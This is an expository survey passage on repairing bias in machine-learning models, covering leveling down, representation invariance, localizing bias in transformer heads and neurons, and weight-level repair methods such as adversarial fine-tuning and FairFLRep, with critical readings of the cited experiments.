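Developers can end up here without intending to. A typical fairness method searches for the most accurate decisions that satisfy an equality constraint. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. In the running example, both groups might end up with a true positive rate of 0.7, with 30 more qualified people selected from B and 50 fewer from A. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the quick-start example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on Adult with three different constraints. Each time, the better-off group lost and the worse-off group gained.

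Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in tabular data. They tested eight methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25% to 63%. They contrast this with earlier studies of image and text models, in which the advantaged group did worse without any gain for the disadvantaged group.

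Leveling down can also occur in tabular models. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, optimizing thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup. Leveling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. Meta built a system called VRS to comply with a legal settlement about how it delivers ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), VRS improved the settlement's metrics but raised costs for advertisers, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

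Taking something from the better-off group can be justified when people compete for limited places. The first correction in the table selects 760 people instead of 700. If the employer can interview only 700, 60 others have to lose their places, but group B gains from their loss. Cancer screening is different, because missing one patient's cancer doesn't help find another's. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some leveling down to remove an entrenched advantage or as a temporary form of protest, but argue that fairness researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify it.

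Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, such as a true positive rate of at least 0.8 in every group. Making one group worse off does not help satisfy it. On Adult, a minimum selection rate closed the gap between women and men without lowering the rate for men, although it reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. These results come from training data, which the paper used because test data were noisier. Chen and colleagues took a simpler approach, applying the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only 0.01 higher on average than when they applied the method to everyone.

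### Does the network have to forget the groups?

Because proxies can reveal group membership, a more radical repair is to remove group information from the network's internal representation. A network that can't tell the groups apart seems unable to treat them differently. The same idea motivates removing race and gender directions from language models. Researchers check for group information by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict group membership from the representation. How well the probe predicts it is called the representation's decodability.

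*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to decode a group attribute, such as sex, from a network does not by itself explain unfairness. A network that has learned only the signs of a disease will still carry information about sex if the disease is more common in one sex. A probe can detect that correlation, but it can't show whether the network uses sex as a shortcut.

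The paper, released in September 2026, distinguishes two ways of removing group information. Let $Z$ be the internal representation. *Marginal invariance* requires $Z$ to have the same distribution in both groups:

$$p(z \mid G = 0) = p(z \mid G = 1)$$

*Class-conditional invariance* requires this only among people with the same true outcome:

$$p(z \mid Y = y, G = 0) = p(z \mid Y = y, G = 1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

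Each kind of invariance guarantees one fairness criterion. The network computes its score from $Z$ alone, so if $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too. Any threshold applied to both groups then selects the same proportion of each, which is demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance means that $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups among qualified people and among unqualified people. The true positive rates and false positive rates are therefore equal across groups, which is equalized odds.

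Marginal invariance also limits accuracy. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the network makes mistakes, so the difference is at most the group's error rate $e$. If both groups have the same selection rate $s$, then

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |s - \pi_0| + |s - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2. The bound covers only the sum, so all of the error can fall on one group.

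Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, mainly with a method that transforms the data until the groups' representations match. They ran each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 1,800 tabular runs and 60 X-ray runs. They measured decodability on held-out data with several types of probe.

Their main results do not use the datasets' natural base rates. The researchers deleted half of the positive cases from the group that already had fewer. In the Adult training data, this left high earners at 6% of women and 31% of men, compared with 11% and 31% before. The results on Adult were:

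| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Decodability of sex (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Removing the group information nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalized odds gap larger and the predictions worse. The equalized odds gap also rose on three other tabular datasets. It fell on COMPAS and in both X-ray tasks, which is compatible with the proofs that informative predictions can't meet both criteria when base rates differ, because those proofs don't imply that the equalized odds gap has to grow.

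The Adult result also depends on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues used thresholds of about 0.2, chosen to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance reduces the equalized odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the network then selects very few people from either group. Its accuracy is 78%, about the same as rejecting everyone would give.

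The class-conditional figure of 0.08 needs checking. The paper's appendix lists equalized odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48 for the three runs, which can't average 0.08. The runs for marginal invariance do match the reported 0.40.

Parikh and colleagues concede that reducing group information can help when a network encodes more of it than accurate prediction requires, as all their ordinarily trained networks did. In the X-ray experiments, for example, marginal alignment at half strength cut the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with almost no loss of AUROC. At nearly full strength, both gaps rose again to about 0.05. The researchers recommend keeping the smallest amount of group information that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

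### The limit on correcting flagged decisions

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, released in August 2026, Jay Barach found that correcting every flagged decision raised the selection ratio for sex on the Adult dataset only to 0.449. Barach attributes the shortfall to proxy leakage, meaning that merit features still contain information about sex. This is plausible, but the audit did not measure leakage separately, and the base rates could also explain the shortfall.

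In the data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes. A perfect predictor would select exactly those people, for a ratio of 0.109 / 0.304 ≈ 0.36. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

| | Before correction | After correction | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.078 | 0.449 | 0.36 |
| Adult, race | 0.386 | 0.582 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.645 | 0.703 | 0.78 |

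Even perfect predictions would fail the four-fifths threshold in all three cases, so a ratio below 0.80 is not evidence of leakage. For sex on Adult, the corrected decisions are closer to parity than perfect predictions would be. COMPAS is the only case where the corrected ratio is clearly below the perfect predictor's, which makes leakage or another fault in the model more plausible there.

The improvement on Adult also came largely from leveling down. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. Correcting them turned 7.1% of all decisions from acceptances into rejections and only 0.9% from rejections into acceptances, which cut the overall selection rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Together with the reported ratios, this implies that the rate for women rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while the rate for men fell from about 18% to 8%. On COMPAS, nearly all the corrections turned rejections into acceptances,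 and the ratio improved much less.

To test for leakage, an auditor could train a classifier to predict sex from education, working hours and type of employer, as Ceccon and colleagues do to measure the strength of proxies. The auditor would then check whether those features give women lower scores than men with the same income. If they don't, the remaining disparity comes from the difference in incomes, and someone has to decide whether income is an acceptable stand-in for merit.

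## Locating the source of bias inside the network

Suppose the employer in the running example decides to raise group B's true positive rate to 0.8. The engineers then have to choose which weights to change. Large networks have billions of weights, and changing them all could damage abilities the engineers want to keep. Many repair methods therefore begin with localization, the process of identifying the layers, neurons or other components responsible for the biased behavior.

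Much of this research concerns language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the choice of a pronoun can depend on a name ten words back. A block of neurons, called an MLP, then processes each token separately. The activation of a neuron or head is its output for a particular input.

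### Four ways to assign responsibility

The method that takes the least compute is to run the same kind of pairs as in a flip test, such as a sentence about a Christian job applicant and the same sentence about a Muslim one, and record which neurons respond differently. A difference shows that a neuron responds to religion, but later layers may not use that response or may cancel it out.

Researchers also train a probe, the kind of classifier used to measure decodability, on each component and rank the components by how well their probes predict the property of interest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this shows only a correlation.

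Gradient methods estimate how much the bias would change if a component's output changed slightly. *Bias A-head?* (2023) multiplies each attention head's output by a mask variable, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 silences it, and uses these variables to calculate each head's contribution to the bias. This takes little compute because one gradient calculation covers every head. But gradients estimate the effect of a small change, and silencing a head completely can have a different effect. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradients as an activation grows from zero to its actual value. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a method of this kind and finds most bias neurons in the top layers, 31 and 32.

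Causal interventions change a component while the network is running. Researchers set its activation to zero, or replace it with the activation from a different input, and check whether the output changes. This gives the most direct evidence that a component affects the behavior, but testing every component separately takes many runs.

### Causal mediation analysis of gender bias

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. If a drug causes headaches, for example, patients may take aspirin, which also affects their health. Vig and colleagues were the first to use the method to locate gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave individual neurons and attention heads the role of the aspirin:

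1. The model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio $y$ = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14 is below 1, so the model favors the stereotype.
2. The researchers replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.
3. They go back to "nurse", but overwrite one component's activation with the value it had for "man". The proportional change in $y$ is now the component's indirect effect.
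4. They also do the reverse, using "man" but holding the component at its "nurse" value. This gives the direct effect, which bypasses the component.

Averaging the indirect effects over many prompts gives a ranking of components.

To study attention heads, the researchers used WinoBias, a dataset of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, and swapped "she" for "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a few heads that increased it could match the total.

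A large indirect effect also doesn't mean that a component carries a stereotype. Passing on the gender of "man" is useful when the sentence is about a man. The components found in the nurse example carry gender information to the output, so silencing them could weaken the stereotype but also cause mistakes in "The man said that".

Later studies found that the location depends on the data and on the version of the model. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) applied three causal methods to GPT-2 small, using sentences like the nurse example. All three methods shared five of their top ten heads, but the heads were mostly in the final layers instead of the middle ones. *What Changed?* (2022) repeated the mediation analysis on versions of GPT-2 after debiasing and fine-tuning, and found that the layers containing the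 top heads varied between versions. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model therefore can't rely on an analysis of the original to locate bias. Mediation analysis also works outside text. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applied it to GLIP, a model that combines images and text, by masking the pixels that show a person.

### Fairness Pruning, step by step

A recent attempt to turn localization into a repair comes from Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, released in July. They worked with three small language models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, which had more Spanish in its training data. The procedure has five steps:

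1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". The researchers wrote 70 pairs in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record every MLP neuron's activation. Each neuron in these models multiplies two signals, and the method records the product.
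3. Give each neuron $i$ a score, the average difference between its activations for the two prompts:

$$\text{BiasScore}_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar a^{(1)}_{i,p} - \bar a^{(2)}_{i,p}\right|$$

   where $P$ is the set of pairs for one category and $\bar a$ is the neuron's average activation over the tokens of a prompt.

4. Rank the neurons and set all the weights of the top $K$ to zero. The researchers used values of $K$ from 1 to 40.
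5. Test the changed model for bias and for general ability.

The bias test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and in disambiguated questions it does. A positive score means that the model's answers lean toward stereotypes, and a negative score means that they lean the other way. The English results for religion were:

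| Model | Neurons set to zero | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing 5 neurons reduced one kind of bias and increased the other, and zeroing 40 made both worse. Only one run in the table brought both scores closer to zero, and it pushed one of them past zero. Across all BBQ categories, four of the eight experiments on the smaller model raised the ambiguous score and four lowered it, but none lowered both scores.

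Individual answers were just as unpredictable. After the researchers zeroed five race neurons, the model wrote that a police officer approaching a Black man at night said "I'm going to have to search you" instead of "I'm going to shoot you". But it also wrote that neighbors hated a new family for not being white, which it had not written before.

Martra and colleagues blame the absolute value in their score. A neuron whose average activation is 0.4 for the Muslim prompt and 0.1 for the Christian one gets the same score as a neuron with the opposite pattern, even if one strengthens a stereotype and the other suppresses it. They propose using prompt pairs where the researcher already knows which prompt triggers the biased answer, so that the score can have a sign.

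This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments have no random control. Zeroing 20 random neurons from the same layers might also move the scores up and down by a few points. The results therefore show that these neurons can affect the answers, but not that they affect them differently from other neurons in those layers.

Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its original scores on five general-ability benchmarks across four experiments. The paper's abstract links this figure to zeroing "at most 40 neurons", but the four experiments zeroed only 5 or 20. The percentages also overstate how much ability the model kept, because they include points it would get by guessing. On one science test, the model kept 97.93% of its score, but the 0.77 points it lost were about 6% of its lead over random guessing. The researchers conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable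 circuits. But the 1B model has 131,072 MLP neurons, and zeroing 20 random ones might do just as little damage.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Localization for repair assumes that the best place to change a behavior is the place where it originates. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts. They used causal tracing, which works by damaging the input and then restoring one part of the network. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then put the original activations back at one place in the network and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

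$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the probability rose to 0.5, for example, the tracing effect would be about 0.54. A large effect suggests that those activations carry the fact.

The researchers did this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly. For each fact, they also used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing the weights of one layer at a time. If tracing found the right place, edits should have worked better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained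 94.8%.

The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation must therefore come from the contrast between the last layer and the others. The negative result for tracing is solid, however. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods, other measures of success and four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

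They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. The same could happen in the hiring network. If the gap arises because one neuron lowers the score of anyone with a career break, an engineer could silence that neuron or adjust a different one to raise the same applicants' scores by the same amount. Both edits would close the gap, but only the first changes the neuron that caused it.

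The study examined short factual statements, and bias may be spread through a network differently. Still, it shows that a successful edit does not, in general, confirm where information is stored.

### Random locations can work equally well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a case where localization appeared to succeed and then failed. It also studied a behavior other than bias, in this case truthfulness. Following an earlier study, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and chose the 16 whose probes best distinguished truthful from false answers. They then shifted those heads' activations in the direction of truthful answers. This worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads, a result many researchers would accept as confirmation of the localization.

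But the edit was calculated from the same activations as the probes, so it was likely to be weak wherever the probes did badly. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing 16 random heads this way often worked as well as editing the 16 chosen ones, and editing the chosen ones worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probing accuracy.

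Each single-head edit acts through one head, but its strength depends on the activations of all the heads in that layer, so the edit is not entirely local. Location still mattered, because edits to 19 of the 24 heads did not match full fine-tuning, but probing failed to predict which locations would work.

### Tests on bias

To repair gender bias in GPT-2 small, Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They compared attention heads chosen by localization with heads chosen at random. Their own localization method, DiffMask+, selects heads by learning a mask over all of them at once. They measured bias with WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, which compares more and less stereotypical versions of a sentence. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

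| Part fine-tuned | Improvement on CrowS-Pairs | Improvement on WinoBias | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads chosen by DiffMask+ | 4.8% | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| Whole model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 44.2% |

On CrowS-Pairs, selecting heads by localization improved the results, while selecting them at random had no effect. On WinoBias, neither set of ten heads produced a statistically significant improvement, but cruder choices did. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the two datasets measure different forms of gender bias, which may involve different components.

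*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026) ran a stricter test of a different method. This method asks a model to choose between two groups, with questions like "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" Choosing a group counts as unfair and declining counts as fair. The method scores each attention head separately on the unfair and fair responses, then silences the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones. Because the original description was ambiguous, Alam tried two versions on each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

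In three of the four runs, silencing the ten selected heads raised the share of unfair answers, by 1, 9 and 11 percentage points. In the fourth, the share fell by 13 points, but 31% of the answers could no longer be classified, so Alam excluded the result as damage to the model. Damage can improve a bias score because a model that produces nonsense rarely expresses a stereotype. *Attention Pruning* (2025), which searches for sets of heads to remove and reports up to 40% less gender bias, contains a more extreme example. According to Alam, random pruning got the best bias score in one comparison there, with a perplexity about a million times the original.

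Alam also silenced ten random sets of heads, each drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. On Qwen, 76% of answers were originally unfair, and silencing the random sets produced shares from 64% to 100%, so a test with only one random set could have been misleading. To check that the experiment could detect a real effect, Alam then silenced heads that scored highly only on the fair responses. Across both models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way.

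It's also unclear what the head scores measure. On Qwen, they had a correlation of −0.95 with response length. But when Alam used prompts that asked for long or short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores among the short answers. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation across all the answers. Among the short answers, the "unfair" label also coincided with the mention of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases, so the data couldn't show which of the two the heads responded to.

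This is strong evidence against the technique, but it is not conclusive, because Alam used 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and ran compressed versions of both models. The audit also gives a reason to doubt another result. Alam standardized the scores within each layer because signals grow larger in deeper layers, so raw scores would mostly reflect layer depth. BiasScore in Fairness Pruning has no such adjustment, which may partly explain why it was highest in the final layer for every combination of model, language and category.

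Localization can also succeed in one setting and fail in another. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for various products, and the model suggested lower prices when the seller had a name associated with Black people. The average gap was −0.59 standard deviations. The researchers silenced neurons that were among the most influential for Black names but not for white names:

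| Where the researchers found the neurons | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| The same prompt | 0.07 |
| Prompts about other products | −0.20 |
| Prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that no universal "bias neuron" exists, at least none that current pruning methods can find. Their comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between contexts. To find neurons that mattered in every other context, they kept only those that appeared in all nine sets. They therefore silenced fewer neurons, which could explain some of the weaker effect.

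### What localization can still offer

Defenders of localization can reply that it may be enough for the method to limit a repair's side effects or reduce the number of places an engineer has to try, even if it doesn't find the single source of a bias.

The results on GPT-2 only partly support the first point. Fine-tuning ten selected heads did much less damage than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning ten random heads did just as little, so the benefit came from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. How an engineer changes a component may also matter. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removes only part of a head's output instead of silencing the whole head.

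Better evidence comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which distinguished the layers that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the later components that turn the fact into an answer. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions as multiple choice or retrained the model on some of the old facts. These edits also had fewer side effects than edits elsewhere, including edits to random components with the same number of weights. Editing the locations found by causal tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model. Localization can therefore help if it identifies the right mechanism, but this study too concerned facts, and bias may not have a comparable lookup stage.

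Using localization to narrow the search is reasonable, since nobody can test every combination of 1,024 heads. However, a localization method is worth the effort only if it finds a head that works in fewer attempts than random choice would. If five in 24 random heads work, as in Wang and Veitch's experiment, an engineer who tries heads at random will need about five attempts on average.

The control that a localization claim needs depends on how much it asserts:

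| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| These components affect the bias | The unmodified model |
| They affect it more than others do | The same change at ten or more random sets of equal size, from the same layers |
| They are the best place for a repair | The best edit found for each of several other places, with equal effort |
| The bias is located only there | Evidence that edits elsewhere fail |

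Each comparison should count broken answers separately, so that damage to the model isn't mistaken for a reduction in bias. The Fairness Pruning experiments support only the first claim. The heads located in GPT-2 passed a limited form of the second test on CrowS-Pairs, with one random set, but did not pass it on WinoBias.

Some localization claims pass the second test. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identified neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for particular languages. Shifting their activations harmed the model's performance in the target language, while shifting random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount had about 1% of the effect. The shifts were fixed, not optimized, so the result doesn't show that these neurons are the best place to change the model.

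Comparing localization methods with one another cannot show whether any of them found the true source of a bias, because nobody knows where a trained network stores it. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that such checks are circular for methods that remove memorized information, and addresses the problem by choosing which weights will store the information before training the model on it. A similar test for bias would plant a known disparity in chosen weights, then check whether localization methods can find it.

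## Changing the weights of a trained classifier

An engineer who has chosen which weights to change still needs new values for them. Ordinary training finds values by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight affects the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work directly on a group gap because the gap depends on yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change in a weight usually flips none of them, so the gap stays constant until a decision flips, then jumps. Repair methods instead try many sets of weights, apply gradient descent to a smooth substitute for the gap, or turn the fairness requirement into constraints for a solver.

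### Three intra-processing methods

Savani and colleagues set the largest acceptable bias in their objective to 0.05 and measure performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of unqualified people the network rejects. The network in the running example selects 580 of 800 qualified applicants and rejects 1,080 of 1,200 unqualified ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.725 + 0.9) / 2 ≈ 0.81. But its equal opportunity gap of 0.20 exceeds the limit, so it scores zero. Raising group B's true positive rate to 0.8 would give a score of 0.85, and lowering group A's to 0.6 would give 0.75. The better correction scores highest, but leveling down still scores far above leaving the network unchanged.

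The researchers proposed three ways to maximize this objective.

*Random perturbation* multiplies each weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so about two thirds of the weights change by less than 10%. It then picks the decision threshold with the highest score on validation data. After many repetitions, it keeps the best version. Every candidate with a bias of 0.05 or more scores zero, whether its bias is just above that limit or far above it, so the search can only find an acceptable network by chance.

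*Layer-wise optimization* changes one layer at a time. A separate model, built from small decision trees, learns to predict the score from the layer's weights. The method uses this model to choose which weights to try next, favoring those with a high or uncertain predicted score. After searching every layer, it keeps the best single-layer change. Searching all layers at once would be more powerful but far too slow.

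*Adversarial fine-tuning* adds a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the gap in a random batch of people from the activations just before the classifier's last layer. The critic's prediction changes smoothly with the classifier's weights, so gradient descent works again. Training alternates between the two networks. When the classifier's turn comes, the method multiplies its ordinary error by

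$$\max\{1,\ 1 + \lambda(|\hat\mu| - \epsilon + \delta)\}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted gap, $\epsilon$ is the limit, $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05, $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\lambda$ = 10, for example, a predicted gap of 0.20 multiplies the error by 2.6. The classifier can reduce this product by making fewer mistakes or by shrinking the predicted gap. Once the predicted gap falls below 0.04, only mistakes count.

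Savani and colleagues also adapted an older training method, in which the critic predicts each person's group instead of the gap. They compared all four intra-processing methods with three post-processing methods on COMPAS, Adult, phone marketing data from a Portuguese bank, and celebrity photographs. On the tabular data, they started from five networks per task and gave each method about 30 minutes. The intra-processing methods generally scored higher, sometimes even on the gap that a post-processing method was designed to close.

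The comparison somewhat favors the intra-processing methods because they could optimize the objective used for scoring, while each post-processing method targeted its own fairness measure. Keeping the bias below 0.05 on the test data was also difficult, which the researchers attribute to the small number of rows. A method that tries many candidates and keeps the best one will tend to pick a network whose gap looks small on the validation data partly by chance.

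### Same data, different random seed

Training starts from random weights, and the random seed determines which ones. Savani and colleagues trained a network with ten different seeds on each of three datasets. The table shows the averages and standard deviations, with the sign of a gap indicating which group does better:

| | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
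| Adult, sex | 0.855 ± 0.002 | −0.198 ± 0.011 | −0.082 ± 0.017 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.901 ± 0.002 | 0.047 ± 0.015 | −0.009 ± 0.051 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.669 ± 0.006 | 0.168 ± 0.016 | 0.194 ± 0.027 |

The researchers describe the spread in bias as an order of magnitude larger than the spread in accuracy. That fits the bank data, where the equal opportunity gap varies about 25 times as much as accuracy, but on COMPAS the ratio is only about 3 to 4.5. Bias varies more partly because the gap is calculated from fewer people than overall accuracy is, so a few changed decisions move it further.

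If the gaps on the bank data follow a normal distribution, about a third of seeds produce an equal opportunity gap larger than 0.05 in either direction, and the rest pass, with nearly identical accuracy. An audit of one network is therefore weak evidence about another network that the same team trained on the same data. Instead of repairing a small tabular model, which takes little compute to train, a team might train several networks, keep the one with the smallest gap and confirm the result on fresh data. This would help little on COMPAS, where the average gap is about seven standard deviations from zero.

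Savani and colleagues also found that the weights contributing most to the bias differ from one random seed to another, so an engineer who retrains a network can't reuse the old list of weights to repair.

### Repairing an image classifier

The celebrity photographs come from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 images. Savani and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of ResNet18, an image network already trained on general photographs, on 40,000 images to predict whether a person counts as young. The groups were people with lighter and darker skin, as labeled by a separate classifier. The researchers dropped images it classified with low confidence and checked 1,000 of the rest by hand.

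| Method | Balanced accuracy with three different seeds |
|---|---|
| No repair | 0.819, 0.823, 0.830 |
| Post-processing: reject option | 0.840, 0.833, 0.852 |
| Post-processing: equalized odds | 0.978, 0.978, 0.977 |
| Post-processing: calibrated equalized odds | 0.837, 0.804, 0.837 |
| Random perturbation | 0.784, 0.777, 0.801 |
| Layer-wise optimization | 0.762, 0.889, 0.750 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.914, 0.917, 0.905 |

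Savani and colleagues count a balanced accuracy score as a success only if the model's bias was also below 0.05, and they cross out scores that missed this limit, so balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to rank the methods. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning suits complex data and models better than the two simpler methods do.

The equalized odds method flips some of the network's decisions, using only the decision and the person's group. This can't make the network better at telling young faces from old ones within either group, so it can't raise balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.98 while equalizing the error rates. The reported scores probably reflect a mistake in the experiment. Adversarial fine-tuning gave the network additional training on labeled images, which may explain some of its gain in accuracy. The experiment had no control that received the same amount of fine-tuning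 without the critic.

### FairFLRep: scoring weights and searching for new values

The methods described so far change whole layers or the whole network. Openja and colleagues change only a few weights, normally in the last layer, which is closest to the decision and has few enough weights to search. They built their tool, FairFLRep, on Arachne, an earlier tool for repairing errors of any kind.

FairFLRep calculates two quantities for each weight. The *gradient loss* is how strongly the error on a set of people responds to the weight. The *forward impact* is how much the weight contributes to the network's output, whether the output is right or wrong. Suppose a network predicts gender from photographs and makes more mistakes about women. FairFLRep calculates both quantities separately for women and men, and for right and wrong answers, and combines each quantity $g$ into a score:

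$$\text{score}(w) = W_{\text{wrong}}\,\frac{g(w \mid \text{wrong, women})}{1 + g(w \mid \text{wrong, men})} - W_{\text{right}}\,\frac{g(w \mid \text{right, women})}{1 + g(w \mid \text{right, men})}$$

The first term favors weights involved more in misclassifying women than in misclassifying men. The second protects weights that the network relies on to classify women correctly. The two factors $W$, which the paper derives from expected and observed frequencies, simplify to ratios. $W_{\text{wrong}}$ is women's error rate divided by men's, and $W_{\text{right}}$ is men's accuracy divided by women's. In the paper's example, the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so $W_{\text{wrong}}$ = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and $W_{\text{right}}$ = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

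FairFLRep scores each weight on gradient loss and forward impact, then selects the weights on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other weight beats on both scores. If the network predicts something like income rather than the sensitive attribute, the formula compares the two true labels instead of right and wrong answers.

FairFLRep uses particle swarm optimization to find new values for the selected weights. It creates 100 "particles", each a complete set of these values. In every round, each particle moves toward a mixture of the best values it has reached and the best that any particle has reached. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after 10 rounds without improvement. The starting values come from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole layer's weights, which keeps the search within the layer's usual range. Openja and colleagues say this also keeps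 the search close to the original weights, but an unusually large weight will probably start far from its old value.

The search minimizes one gap on the repair set and ignores accuracy. It does not discourage leveling down, so a network that selected nobody would get a perfect score. The only protection against this is indirect, because the search can change only the chosen weights.

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four image datasets (FairFace, UTKFace, LFW and CelebA) and four tabular ones (Student, COMPAS, Adult and MEPS, a survey of medical spending). They ran 21 experiments, 30 times each. In eight of them, an image network predicted gender, which was also the sensitive attribute. The paper's definitions of the fairness measures do not fit these cases, because a perfect gender classifier labels every man and no woman as male, which is the largest possible gap in selection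 rates. The results make sense only if a "positive" outcome here means a correct answer.

The eight networks and four measures give 32 comparisons with each competing method:

| Compared with | Fairness: better / tied / worse | Accuracy: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne, which ignores fairness in both stages | 29 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 3 / 19 |
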